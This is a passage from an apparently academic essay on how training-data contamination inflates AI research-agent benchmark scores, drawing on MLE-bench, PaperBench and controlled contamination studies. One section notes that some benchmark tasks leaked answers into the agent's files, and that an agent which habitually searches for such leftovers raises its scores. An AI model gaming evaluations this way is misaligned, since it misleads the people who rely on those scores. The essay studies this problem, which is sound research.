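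The problem is easier at run time, because a researcher can alter a document without changing the model. Luo and Peng (*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, 2026) gave models the same question in three conditions: with no added source, with a source containing the correct answer, and with a matching source containing a wrong one. Success was 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. The wrong-answer source controls for the effect of reading an extra document, though the gap also includes any harm the wrong answer does. The experiment measures how models use an answer they find during the test and can't show what they learned in training.

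For training data, the main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) explains that a model either trained on a text or didn't, so one of the two outcomes is always unobserved and must be estimated. Feldman and Zhang calculated that leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. They instead trained on random subsets, so that each run provided information about every example, and needed 2,000 runs for ImageNet and 4,000 for smaller datasets. Zhang and colleagues warn that the difference between a single pair of models is mostly noise. Their rankings of documents became fairly stable at around 96 models.

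An evaluator testing one set of documents needs fewer runs than that, but each would be a full training run of a leading model. Variation between the agent's attempts adds more noise. If an agent wins a medal about half the time, 100 attempts with each of two models give a standard error of 7 percentage points on the difference between their medal rates. At 24 GPU hours per attempt, those 200 attempts take 4,800 GPU hours for one competition, not including training.

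Bordt and Pawelczyk reduce the training required by running ten experiments in a single training run, with models of up to 2.7 billion weights. Together, the experiments change 1.8% of the training text, and a separate test found negligible interference between them. One experiment added benchmark questions and their answers to the training text. Scores were about 1 point higher on questions repeated four times than on comparable unseen questions, and 19 points higher on questions repeated 144 times.

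### Copies of a mathematics test in the training data

The most tightly controlled of these experiments tests a much simpler task than MLE-bench does. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that require written solutions. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million weights, on web text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems with their solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, so the experiment makes the counterfactual comparison directly, though with only one run per setting.

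Including up to 10 copies of the test set in the training data made little difference to the share of problems solved. At around 100 copies, the score jumped to near its maximum. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model trained on 20 tokens per weight, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of that model's training data.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems, one with the text reworded but the numbers kept, and one with the numbers changed but the wording kept. Scores fell to between 0 and 0.04% on both, however many copies the model had seen. If the altered problems are the comparable tasks, the whole effect is excess. But this result is partly due to the models' small size. They could solve almost no MATH problems even without contamination, so they had little chance of learning general mathematics from the copies. Schaeffer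 and colleagues acknowledge that memorization and real reasoning could interact in large models in ways their experiment can't show.

In the same experiment, a single copy barely changed the number of problems the models solved, but it clearly raised the probability they gave to the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the error of the uncontaminated models and used it to predict the error with unlimited computing power. Almost all the contaminated models, including those that had seen just one copy, had a lower error than this prediction. An auditor who looked only at these probabilities would report contamination in models whose scores had hardly changed.

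Later training changed the result again. More fresh text diluted the effect of the copies. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) on MATH's separate training problems helped models that had seen few copies of the test but increased the error of models that had seen many, apparently because they forgot the memorized solutions. In the formula, $A$ therefore has to include every stage of training, since the same documents could raise the score by many points after the first stage but only a few after the last.

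Larger models need fewer copies to memorize a question. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and inserted test questions into the training data of one model in each pair. They randomly chose how often each question appeared, from never to 256 times. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single appearance raised accuracy on a question on three of the benchmarks. Accuracy on questions that never appeared mostly stayed the same and fell on one benchmark, so nearly all of the effect was again specific to the questions the models had seen. Seeing only a paraphrase of a question didn't raise accuracy on it either. A corpus five times larger weakened memorization, and 1-billion-weight models that saw the questions only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end.

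### Documents about invented events

A competition write-up is more like a news report than a test question with its answer, because it contains useful facts in running prose. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) studied documents of this kind, using facts no model could have known. The researchers had GPT-4o invent events and write about each one in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the documents, and the researchers tested models only on the questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without reading the documents.

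They then fine-tuned existing models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. The models saw the documents but never the questions. In one version of the experiment, the researchers held back all the documents about a third of the events, so questions about those events can serve as comparable tasks. The results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, on questions with four options, were:

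| Questions about | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.91% | 45.31% | 13.40 |
| Held-out events | 30.51% | 43.44% | 12.93 |

The excess is less than half a point. Its standard error, calculated from the published counts and treating the questions as independent, is about 1.7 points, so the excess could easily be zero. An evaluator who looked only at the first row would attribute a 13-point effect to the documents and might call all of it contamination.

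The model can't have learned facts about the held-out events, so it must have learned something else. A control model trained only on web text did not improve, so the fiction caused the gain. Part of the gain came from a flaw in the questions. About a third of them included the option "Western and Eastern", which the model often preferred at first. Of the questions it learned to answer, it had switched from that option on 26% in the trained group and 30% in the held-out group. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also suspect that the invented events resemble one another more than they had intended.

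Their experiment gives a reason for caution about using recitation as a sign of contamination. Models trained on compact outlines of the events, which listed the people, places and facts, memorized the outlines almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. Models trained on varied prose about the events improved more, even though they memorized less of the wording.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

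Unlearning is a substitute for retraining that takes less compute. It alters a finished model's weights to remove particular knowledge, for instance by training the model to assign lower probability to the relevant texts. Most work on unlearning aims to protect privacy or copyright, or to remove dangerous information. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes using it as a test of scientific discovery.

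The experimenter chooses a known result, such as a theorem, and lists everything that would give it away. Yang calls this list the forget-closure. It includes proofs, paraphrases, intermediate results that imply the theorem, and longer chains of reasoning that lead to it. The experimenter makes the model unlearn all of this, then gives it the basic axioms and tools and asks it to derive the theorem again. A proof-checking program checks the result. Yang also suggests a version with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a longer text, where hidden tests would check the model's code. He treats success as evidence that the model can construct knowledge, and failure as a sign that it depends on stored fragments. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

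Yang lists the main technical obstacles. A model may reconstruct deleted knowledge from related facts. It may also retain the knowledge but not reveal it until given a clever prompt. A little further training can restore the knowledge too. Any of these would make a success hard to interpret, and he proposes checks for each.

A model's failure after unlearning is at least as ambiguous. The forget-closure includes intermediate results that the theorem's original discoverer may have known, so the model could fail because the experimenter removed too much. Unlearning can also damage related skills. Yang would check for damage on unrelated benchmarks, but the specificity test requires related ones. If a model forgets the string-searching algorithm and also gets worse at every other problem about strings, its failure is weak evidence that it had relied on memory.

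For MLE-bench, unlearning a winner's post would estimate the counterfactual score only if the altered model behaved like one that had never been trained on the post. Yang's broader test also requires more than machine-learning engineering does, since an engineer can use gradient boosting without being able to reinvent it.

### Long research tasks

None of these experiments involved an agent that writes and debugs code for a day, so their numbers don't transfer to MLE-bench or PaperBench, though some of the mechanisms probably do.

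Verbatim recall becomes less reliable as the text gets longer. Schaeffer and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token; at zero, it always picks the most probable one. When the training data included 316 copies of the test, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens. On solutions of 400 tokens, it eliminated almost all correct answers. A competition-winning program can run to thousands of tokens, so an agent is unlikely to recite one in full unless its model saw many copies.

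This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent doesn't need perfect recall. A wrong token in a memorized mathematics solution can spoil everything after it, but an agent that misremembers a line of code gets an error message and can fix the line. It can also use the winner's main idea or settings without remembering any of the code. FictionalQA is the closer parallel for this kind of knowledge, and its models trained on varied accounts gained more than those that memorized outlines. Posts, notebooks and courses provide similarly varied accounts of popular competition solutions.

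The amount of exposure needed to raise a model's score on a research task is unknown. Larger models memorize a document from fewer copies, but each copy has less effect in a larger corpus. Leading models are far larger, and trained on far more data, than the models in these experiments.

The experimental design carries over to MLE-bench better than the results do. A developer that is about to train a model anyway could leave the write-ups for a random half of MLE-bench's competitions out of the corpus, then compare the trained agent's average result on the two halves. Wei and colleagues did this with test questions, and it needs only one training run. Any general know-how in the remaining write-ups would help on both halves and cancel out, so the difference would estimate the average excess directly, though roughly. If results varied between competitions with a standard deviation of 30 percentile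 points, the standard error with 75 competitions would be about 7 points. A 13-point excess would be just about detectable, but a 5-point one would not.

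## Does the answer depend on what the evaluation claims to show?

Suppose an agent beats 80% of the human entrants in the taxi-fare competition, and 13 of those points are excess, as in the invented example. On a comparable competition without write-ups, it would beat about 67%. A company that only needs an agent better than the average entrant can still rely on the result. A company that expects to beat 80% of the field on its next problem can't, and anyone who reports that the agent belongs in the top quarter of entrants is wrong. If $S$ is the reported score, $e$ the excess and $\tau$ the score that a claim requires, the claim survives when

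$$S - e \ge \tau$$

The subtraction helps only with claims about a level of performance. It can't show whether the agent devised its method itself, or whether somebody had already published it.

### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Psychologists ran into this problem when they tried to test things they couldn't observe directly, such as intelligence. They call a conclusion from a test score valid to the degree that evidence and theory support it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI and quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." One test can therefore support some conclusions but not others. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) had already applied a version of this idea to machine learning, defining construct validity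 as how well an experimental setting relates to a research claim.

Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Someone might conclude that the system can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Accuracy on the textbook questions is a criterion, something researchers can measure directly, so they can check the first conclusion by giving the system the questions. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract ability that can only be inferred from its effects. A claim about it needs much more support, including evidence that the scores don't simply reflect memorization.

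Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) offers a way to find where such a conclusion fails. He has testers write out each inference between a performance and a decision, then examine the weakest ones. For a medal in MLE-bench, the chain could look like this:

1. Scoring: the submission earned a medal, so the agent built a good predictor. If the agent wrote down test labels from memory, this inference fails.
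2. Generalization: the agent wins medals in these 75 competitions, so it would win them in similar ones. Recalled write-ups can break this inference even when the agent did build the predictor.
3. Extrapolation: the agent would win medals in similar competitions, so it can do machine-learning work in a company or laboratory. The main threat here is the difference between a tidy contest and an untidy job.
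4. Decision: the agent can do this work, so its developer should add safeguards. This step also depends on how costly each kind of mistake would be.

A claim that stops after the scoring step can survive contamination that ruins the generalization step.

Few benchmark developers explain their reasoning this fully. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, even though the reviewers accepted an argument that the tasks resembled real work as evidence. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

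### Four claims and six kinds of knowledge

People draw at least four conclusions from the scores of research agents. The most modest is that an agent can do routine engineering, which means using everything it knows to build a reasonably good predictor when given a clear problem and some data. A more demanding conclusion is that it will do as well on new tasks as it did on the benchmark. A third is that it is as good as the human competitors it is compared with. The most ambitious is that it can find methods nobody has published.

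The table shows how each kind of prior knowledge from the Jigsaw example affects each of these claims, assuming that the agent used the knowledge to earn its score. "Fatal" means that the score gives the claim no support, and "harmful" means that the score makes the claim look better supported than it is.

| Prior knowledge | Can do routine engineering | Will do as well on new tasks | Equals human competitors | Can find unpublished methods |
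|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test labels | Fatal | Fatal | Fatal | Fatal |
| Winning code | Harmful, unless the job is to adapt existing code | Fatal | Fatal, if the competitors had to write their own | Fatal |
| Exact settings | Mostly harmless | Harmful | Harmful, if the competitors had to search for them | Harmless, if the method itself is new |
| Main idea | Harmless | Harmless, if it helps as much elsewhere | Harmful, if the competitors lacked it | Fatal |
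| Bare fact that a method worked | Harmless | Slightly harmful | Slightly harmful, if the competitors lacked it | Harmful |
| General know-how | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

Recall of winning code is harder to judge than recall of test labels, especially for the routine-engineering claim. An engineer who found a finished program for her problem should use it. An agent that reconstructs such a program from memory also shows some useful skills, since it still has to install the right libraries, fix errors and complete a training run. But a company's own data seldom comes with a finished program, and the score isn't evidence that the agent would manage without one. Starace and colleagues relied on the same distinction when they banned the original authors' repositories from PaperBench. If the evaluation claims to measure how well an agent adapts existing code, however, recalling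 that code is part of the skill.

Remembering exact settings affects the first two claims differently. An agent that remembers a good learning rate still has to prepare the data, build the network and train it, so a decent result shows that it can do those things. But the score overestimates how well the agent would do on a new problem, where it would have to search for the learning rate and might settle on a worse one.

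The entries for human competitors depend on what they could read at the time and the rules they competed under. Examining the agent's training data can't establish either.

A claim that an agent discovered an unpublished method needs a different kind of evidence. An earlier publication of the method refutes the claim even if the model never read it and would have scored the same without it. Relying on general know-how doesn't count against the claim, even though the agent would score far worse without it, because every human discoverer relies on it too. To test a claim of discovery, an evaluator has to search the literature as well as the training data.

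Merely knowing that a method worked also matters more for this claim than for the others. Researchers spend much of their time on directions that fail, so an agent that already knows which direction succeeded skips part of the work it is supposed to show it can do.

These differences affect how general rules about memorization should be applied. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) contains a rubric for judging studies of AI systems. To get the best mark for construct validity, a study must test and rule out alternative explanations such as memorization, or at least address them. This requirement makes sense for claims about discovery, because a memorized method would explain the result without any discovery. In routine engineering, remembering how cross-validation works is part of the skill being tested, so a study doesn't need to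 rule out that kind of memory.

### What developers conclude from their tests

The MLE-bench paper makes all four claims, or something close to them. Chan and colleagues write that the benchmark evaluates core skills such as preparing large datasets, managing long training scripts and debugging poor models, which is a claim about routine engineering. They built it to be a "robust measure of real-world progress", which requires the results to carry over to new tasks. They also compare agents with people, noting that o1-preview won an average of seven gold medals and that Kaggle requires five for its Grandmaster title. They immediately qualify this comparison because some of the competitions never awarded medals, the data and grading differ slightly from the originals, and the agents often have newer technology than the entrants had.

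Chan and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench can probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. This goes well beyond what the medals measure, though it doesn't extend to discovering new methods. They note that the competitions come with clear problem statements, clean data and a fixed metric, whereas researchers often have to work out the problem, the dataset and the metric for themselves. An agent with no contamination could win every medal and still be bad at working these out.

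The same gap appears when researchers apply a medal rate to a safety framework. Chan and colleagues match it to "model autonomy" in OpenAI's framework, autonomous capabilities in Anthropic's, and machine-learning research and development in Google DeepMind's, all dating from 2023 and 2024. The medal rate most directly supports a claim about engineering on well-specified problems. A claim about autonomy or research needs further premises, for instance that the agent can choose a worthwhile problem when nobody provides one. PaperBench supports a claim about implementing a method that someone else has described, but not one about discovery, because the agent receives the paper's idea at the start.

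Developers also make such leaps with tests unrelated to research agents. Salaudeen and colleagues cite a 2024 example in which Anthropic presented accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. They distinguish a narrow claim about multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry from a wider one about specialized scientific questions, and from the much wider claim that AI systems have general reasoning abilities that transfer beyond current human specialization. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites earlier evidence that evaluations of agents often fail to support the productivity claims people base on them.

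### Overstating and understating what an agent can do

Salaudeen and colleagues borrow terms from psychological testing for two opposite mistakes an evaluator can make. Criterion contamination occurs when something extraneous affects an assessment, and criterion deficiency occurs when the assessment leaves out a relevant part of performance. A recalled winning program contaminates a test of whether an agent can handle new problems. An evaluator who removes the agent's ordinary knowledge to prevent this makes the test deficient, because the agent will have that knowledge when people use it.

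The taxi-fare example shows how large the second mistake can be. The agent's reported score was 80%, and removing all texts on gradient boosting lowered it to 50%. No memory of boosting influenced the 50% score, but the agent will have that knowledge when people use it, so the best forecast for a comparable new competition is still about 67%.

Bean and colleagues recommend that if a benchmark requires knowledge it isn't meant to measure, evaluators should test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores, so that a model isn't penalized for lacking it. This works well for a test of common-sense reasoning, where the facts are incidental. But knowing which methods exist is part of machine-learning engineering ability, so adjusting for that knowledge removes some of what the test should measure.

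Whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate an agent depends on what the score is for. A buyer comparing agents loses money by trusting an inflated score. For a developer that uses the test as a warning, a score that is too low is the greater risk. Suppose the developer would add safeguards once an agent could beat 60% of entrants on new competitions. The reported score of 80% and the corrected estimate of 67% would both trigger the safeguards, but the stripped-down score of 50% would not.

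A simple calculation shows how the balance of costs should affect the decision. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent really has the dangerous capability, $C_m$ the cost of missing it and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of $p\,C_m$, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_f$. The developer should raise the alarm when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

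If failing to take necessary precautions is nine times as bad as taking unnecessary ones, the developer should take precautions once the probability that they are necessary exceeds 10%. It doesn't need to prove first that an agent's high score is free of contamination.

Inflated scores are still a problem for a warning system. If staff learn that the benchmark rewards recall, they may dismiss a high score that reflects a real gain in ability. Task-specific recall is also little evidence of danger, because an agent improving next year's AI models will be working on problems with no write-ups. A sensible warning test would remove or correct for task-specific knowledge where possible and leave general know-how alone.

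Contamination matters less when an agent scores badly, because an agent that fails even though its model may have read the winners' accounts would probably fail without them too. A low score on a contaminated benchmark can therefore be decent evidence that an agent lacks an ability, if nothing else held it back. On MLE-bench, limits on attempts and time often held agents back. Allowing o1-preview eight attempts per competition instead of one raised the share of competitions in which it won a medal from 16.9% to 34.1%. GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when Chan and colleagues extended its time limit from 24 to 100 hours. A developer who wants to argue that a model is not yet capable has to rule out a tight budget or a poor scaffold as the cause of its low score, and these can matter more than contamination.

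### Can agents find something new?

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) addresses the most ambitious claim by measuring whether agents' solutions were new as well as useful. The study used 10 MLE-bench competitions involving images, text and tables. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in the AIDE scaffold, and Qwen3-32B in both AIDE and AIRA-Dojo, another scaffold that searches through candidate programs. Each combination of model and scaffold made eight attempts at every competition, with at most eight hours and ten working solutions per attempt.

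To measure novelty, the researchers collected all the public Kaggle notebooks with valid scores for each competition, which numbered between 877 and 3,747. For each of an agent's solutions, a program retrieved the notebooks with the most similar approaches. GPT-5 then compared the solution with those notebooks on six aspects, including the core algorithm, data representation and training strategy. An aspect counted as new only if it differed from every retrieved notebook. The resulting score ranged from 0 to 4.

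| Solutions | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| Bronze-level notebooks | 0.293 |
| Silver-level notebooks | 0.524 |
| Gold-level notebooks | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-32B in AIRA-Dojo | 0.800 |
| Qwen3-32B in AIDE | 0.838 |
| GPT-5 in AIDE | 1.423 |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |

GPT-5's solutions were nearly twice as novel as the gold-level notebooks, and it beat them on 9 of the 10 competitions. (The exception was predicting the pressure in a medical ventilator.) Qwen's averages were statistically indistinguishable from the gold-level ones. The last row is a control that shows what the measure gives for competent programs that address the wrong problem. GPT-5's solutions scored well below it, so they weren't merely irrelevant.

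The novelty didn't lead to good results. Only 17 of GPT-5's 80 runs (21.25%) reached medal level, compared with 10.85% of Qwen's runs in AIDE. Bhushan and colleagues examined 92 solutions that were among the most novel and the least successful. In 80 of them, the agent went on to refine the same approach, and the median change in performance was zero. In one run on cassava diseases, GPT-5 reached the maximum novelty score early and then got the same accuracy six times in a row.

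The notebooks from "medal-winning humans" reached medal level, but their creators submitted them after the competitions had closed, when they could read the winners' accounts and reuse the best ideas. Such notebooks ought to score low on novelty, and in two of the competitions the gold-level ones averaged exactly zero. The people who did best during a contest often kept their work private until the deadline. The study therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is more original than the people who won the competitions. The researchers compared each human notebook only with earlier ones, but each agent solution with the whole collection. This favours the humans and makes GPT-5's lead more impressive, but it is still a lead over notebooks submitted after the competitions closed.

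Bhushan and colleagues define "new" only relative to the notebooks for one competition, because nobody can compare a solution with everything ever written. An agent that borrowed a well-known technique from a textbook or another Kaggle competition could earn a high score if no retrieved notebook had used it. So the study can show that an agent departed from the approaches people had tried on a task, but not that it found a method nobody had published.

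The study is more useful as evidence about contamination. Bhushan and colleagues argue that the high novelty scores count against the idea that agents merely memorized strategies, although they can't verify what the models had read. Their argument is convincing for GPT-5's average solution but less so for the medals, because the average could be high even if the 17 successful runs followed familiar approaches and the rest tried new ones that failed. Measuring the novelty of the medal-level runs alone would be a better test. For 38.7% of GPT-5's solutions, the most similar human notebook dated from late in the competition or after it. Bhushan and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning leads GPT-5 towards more mature solutions, but a model that had read the later notebooks in training could produce the same pattern.

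Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, largely avoided the problem of recall by giving agents research questions from unpublished work. Since the models had little chance of having read the answers, the study is better evidence of engineering ability than a medal in an old competition. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors, who knew the questions best, rejected both results. This illustrates why claims about engineering ability and claims about research quality need separate tests. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail in this way.

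### Choosing the claim after seeing the score

A drawback of tying contamination to the claim is that a developer can defend a score by changing the claim afterward. A developer might announce that its agent will win medals in half of all new competitions, then discover that the training data was full of winners' write-ups. It could respond that it only ever meant to show routine engineering, and that the score is still valid for that purpose. This defense fails under the overlap definition, because changing the claim doesn't change whether the write-ups were in the training data.

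The best reply is to make developers state their claims before they run the test. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes evaluation claims as "measurement contracts", and its first step is to check whether the requested measurement is defined for the case at hand. For MLE-bench, a developer might write: "With no internet access, an agent running on this model will win medals in at least 40% of the Kaggle competitions that open after its training data ends." This claim specifies the situation and the level of performance. It also implies that general know-how is legitimate, because it can't inflate the evidence for the claim the way write-ups of the old competitions can. Others could try to disprove the claim by running the agent on new competitions. Bean and colleagues suggest adding negative definitions when a term is contested. For example, a developer could specify in advance that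 reciting a winner's program doesn't count as engineering.

Salaudeen and colleagues are more relaxed about the order, and allow researchers to start with a measurement and work backwards to the claims it can support. They see this as an advantage because researchers would otherwise throw away imperfect tests they could still learn from. This needn't conflict with stating claims beforehand. A developer that finds contamination can fall back on a narrower claim, as long as it openly withdraws the broader one and checks that the evidence supports what is left. It would be an abuse to keep the publicity from the original claim while defending only the weaker one.

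Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026) state a narrow claim unusually clearly in *AgentGA*. Their system runs a series of agents in which later ones can inspect the files of successful earlier ones. On 16 tabular Kaggle competitions, it beat an average of 71.13% of the teams on the leaderboard, compared with 57.61% for AIDE running on the same model. Tan and colleagues say these figures should be read as the system's performance given whatever public knowledge its model brings, not as a measure of solving each task from scratch. They did not try to remove contamination from the benchmark.

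For their main purpose, comparing two systems, this is mostly reasonable. Both systems use the same model and so start with the same memories, which should cancel out part of the inflation. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the cancellation may be incomplete, because one system could be better at drawing out what the model remembers, and they didn't measure this. (The systems also differed in another way that affects the comparison: AgentGA used about a thousand times as many tokens as AIDE.)

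The name of their metric, "Exceeds % of Human", suggests a much broader claim. Tan and colleagues warn in an appendix that it measures leaderboard position and not true human ability, since leaderboards mix serious competitors with casual entrants and automated tools. They also warn that small differences in score can produce large differences in rank, which applies to Jigsaw too. In one competition, an improvement from 0.87139 to 0.87899 moved their system from 557th place to 18th. The abstract includes the percentages and the word "human" but neither warning.

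Stating claims in advance has limits too. A developer can choose a claim so narrow that almost nothing could refute it, such as that its agent earned these medals in these 75 competitions. Contamination wouldn't make that claim false, but hardly anyone needs to know whether it is true. Scores are also often used by people who didn't produce them. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that the classification brings extra obligations for developers. A careful statement in a benchmark paper doesn't bind a regulator who uses the score this way. The regulator is making a new claim, about risk, and has to decide again which kinds of prior knowledge would make the score misleading.

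## Where does recalling a winning solution end and knowing the craft begin?

An agent's use of general know-how doesn't weaken any of the four claims, but most of them fail when it reproduces the winner's program from memory. Much of what an agent knows falls between these two cases. An agent that enters Jigsaw might average several networks, retrain on its own predictions for the test comments, and use a learning rate without testing others. Its evaluator has to decide which of these choices are engineering and which repeat somebody else's answer.

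Four criteria can help distinguish recalling a solution from knowing the craft: how specific the knowledge is to one task, whether a competent practitioner could reach it from the task materials, whether it helps on similar tasks, and whether the agent checked it by experiment. Each works in ordinary cases but can fail.

### How specific is the knowledge to one task?

Retraining the model without the write-ups would measure specificity directly, but evaluators can rarely afford that, so they have to judge it from the content of what the model recalls. Pseudo-labelling makes sense for many datasets, while a list of weights for averaging the winner's particular networks makes sense for only one. The source of the knowledge is a poor guide, since the Jigsaw forum thread contained a lesson about AUC that applies to every competition using that metric.

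An agent can have knowledge specific to one dataset without contamination. An agent that counts the labels in Jigsaw's training data learns how rare threats are in that dataset. That fact is useless elsewhere, but the agent got it by looking at the data, as any engineer would.

The criterion can also let a stored answer through. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, point out that a gold-medal notebook from the second round of Kaggle's AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize reuses code from the first round's winning solution. Because that code is useful in two competitions, it looks less specific than most winning programs, but an agent that recites it in the first round is still reciting the winner's program.

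### Could a practitioner reach it from the task materials?

An agent gets no unfair help from using anything that a competent engineer could work out with the same description, data, computer and 24 hours, having read nothing else about the competition. This holds even if the model's training data included a write-up that contains it. MLE-bench suits this criterion fairly well, because Chan and colleagues kept only competitions whose descriptions an entrant can understand without the discussion board.

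Anyone who knows pseudo-labelling could think to use it on Jigsaw, since the competition gives every entrant the unlabelled test comments. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, a 2026 comparison of agent systems, reports a similar case from an MLE-bench competition on grading eye disease. Two runs of the same system, one using GLM 5.2 and the other Kimi K3, arrived at a form of pseudo-labelling that trains on predicted probabilities instead of definite labels. Neither run had access to the other, and no run of the three rival systems used the method on this task. The study calls this independent rediscovery. But both models may have been trained on the same winners' posts, in which case their agreement isn't evidence that either could have worked the method out.

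Sometimes the task materials give the answer away. *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?* (2026) examines tests in which an agent proposes molecules and a program scores them. One task, "celecoxib_rediscovery", scores molecules by their similarity to celecoxib, a known drug. A chemist could win by writing down the drug's structure, and so can a language model, without any search. The study hid the task's name, the reference molecules, or both, and concluded that these hints account for most of the apparent gain. The score was therefore poor evidence of skill at optimization, even though the knowledge was reachable from the task materials.

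A winning idea also tends to look obvious in hindsight. An evaluator could first ask engineers who don't know the competition to list the approaches they would try, then compare the list with the winner's solution.

### Does it help on similar tasks?

Jin and colleagues tested how much of the knowledge in winning solutions carries over to other competitions. They sorted 160 Kaggle competitions into 12 subject areas and held out one from each. A program then turned the winners' code and write-ups from the other 148 into written advice. The researchers had excluded from this material any competition that a held-out one could have influenced, such as a later round of the same series.

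This advice raised an agent's normalized score on the held-out competitions by 123.9%. When the agent could open the advice as needed, it improved on all 12, and 11 of the gains were statistically significant. On an energy-forecasting task, every run with the advice beat the best run without it, although none of the related competitions involved energy. Winners' write-ups therefore contain a lot of general know-how. The researchers supplied the advice at run time, so their result doesn't measure how much of this know-how a model learns from the same write-ups in training.

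Competitions that are still open offer a stricter check. *CoMind* (2025) entered its agent in eight of them and took the ranks from Kaggle's live leaderboards. Nobody writes up a winning solution before the contest ends, so any technique the agent remembered from older contests had to work on a new problem.

However, some tricks transfer between benchmark tasks without being part of the job. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* lists three MLE-bench competitions whose preparation scripts left the answers, or data that reveals them, among the files given to the agent. In a task on kidney images, the test folder contained the outlines that the agent was supposed to predict. A habit of searching for such leftovers would raise scores on all three tasks but wouldn't help a company that wants predictions about next month's customers. Models may have read about such tricks, since Tan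 and colleagues include discussions of leaks in the Kaggle material that could be in training data. If transfer to similar tasks is the criterion for knowing the craft, those tasks have to come from the situation that the evaluator's claim is about. Otherwise, the criterion rewards knowledge of the benchmark's flaws.

### Did the agent check it by its own experiments?

A good engineer treats a remembered technique as a suggestion and tests it. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* prints part of an agent's log from a competition about tweets. After training on one round of pseudo-labels, the agent generated a second round and trained for one more pass through the data. Its cross-validation score rose from 0.7199 to 0.7212, with gains on four of the five folds, and it submitted the new version. The agent had changed two things at once, so it couldn't tell which helped, but it based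 its decision to submit on results from this dataset.

Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HapBO*, build the same attitude into a program that searches for good settings. A person or a language model first describes where good settings probably lie. The program converts the description into a number $\pi(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each configuration $x$. It also estimates from the trials so far how promising each configuration is, and multiplies that estimate by

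$$M(x) = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\pi(x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the degree of trust in the description. Its maximum is 0.9, so the multiplier never falls below 0.1. A mistaken belief can delay a good configuration but can't rule it out, and enough contrary results will overturn the belief.

Checking a remembered answer doesn't demonstrate skill. An agent that remembers the winner's exact settings can confirm them with one training run, while the winner may have needed hundreds to find them. That run shows only that the settings work. Requiring a check is also too strict, because an experienced engineer who uses a standard learning rate without testing it has done nothing wrong.

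### Hyperparameters and the search they save

The difference between know-how and a stored result is easiest to measure with hyperparameters. Suppose that an agent on Jigsaw has to choose among 16 learning rates, 8 numbers of passes through the data and 8 sets of averaging weights. That makes 16 × 8 × 8 = 1,024 configurations. If all of them seem equally plausible and the agent names the best one at once, its memory has supplied

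$$\log_2 1024 = 10 \text{ bits}$$

of information that a search would have had to find. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates.

Training runs are a much less efficient way to get information, since each one mainly tests a single configuration. If a run takes half an hour, an agent can do 48 in MLE-bench's 24 hours. It would have less than a 5% chance of trying the best configuration if it chose them at random. An agent that remembers the best configuration needs only one run and can use the other 47 for something else.

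Configurations are seldom equally plausible to someone who knows the craft. If a competent practitioner would give the best configuration a probability $p$ before running anything, naming it supplies

$$I = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits beyond ordinary know-how. An engineer who can dismiss all but 64 of the 1,024 configurations has already supplied 4 of the 10 bits from experience, and recall adds the other 6. If half of all engineers would try a certain configuration first, recalling it adds only one bit. A common default learning rate is therefore general know-how, even when a winner also used it. An unusual combination that someone found by long search is a stored result.

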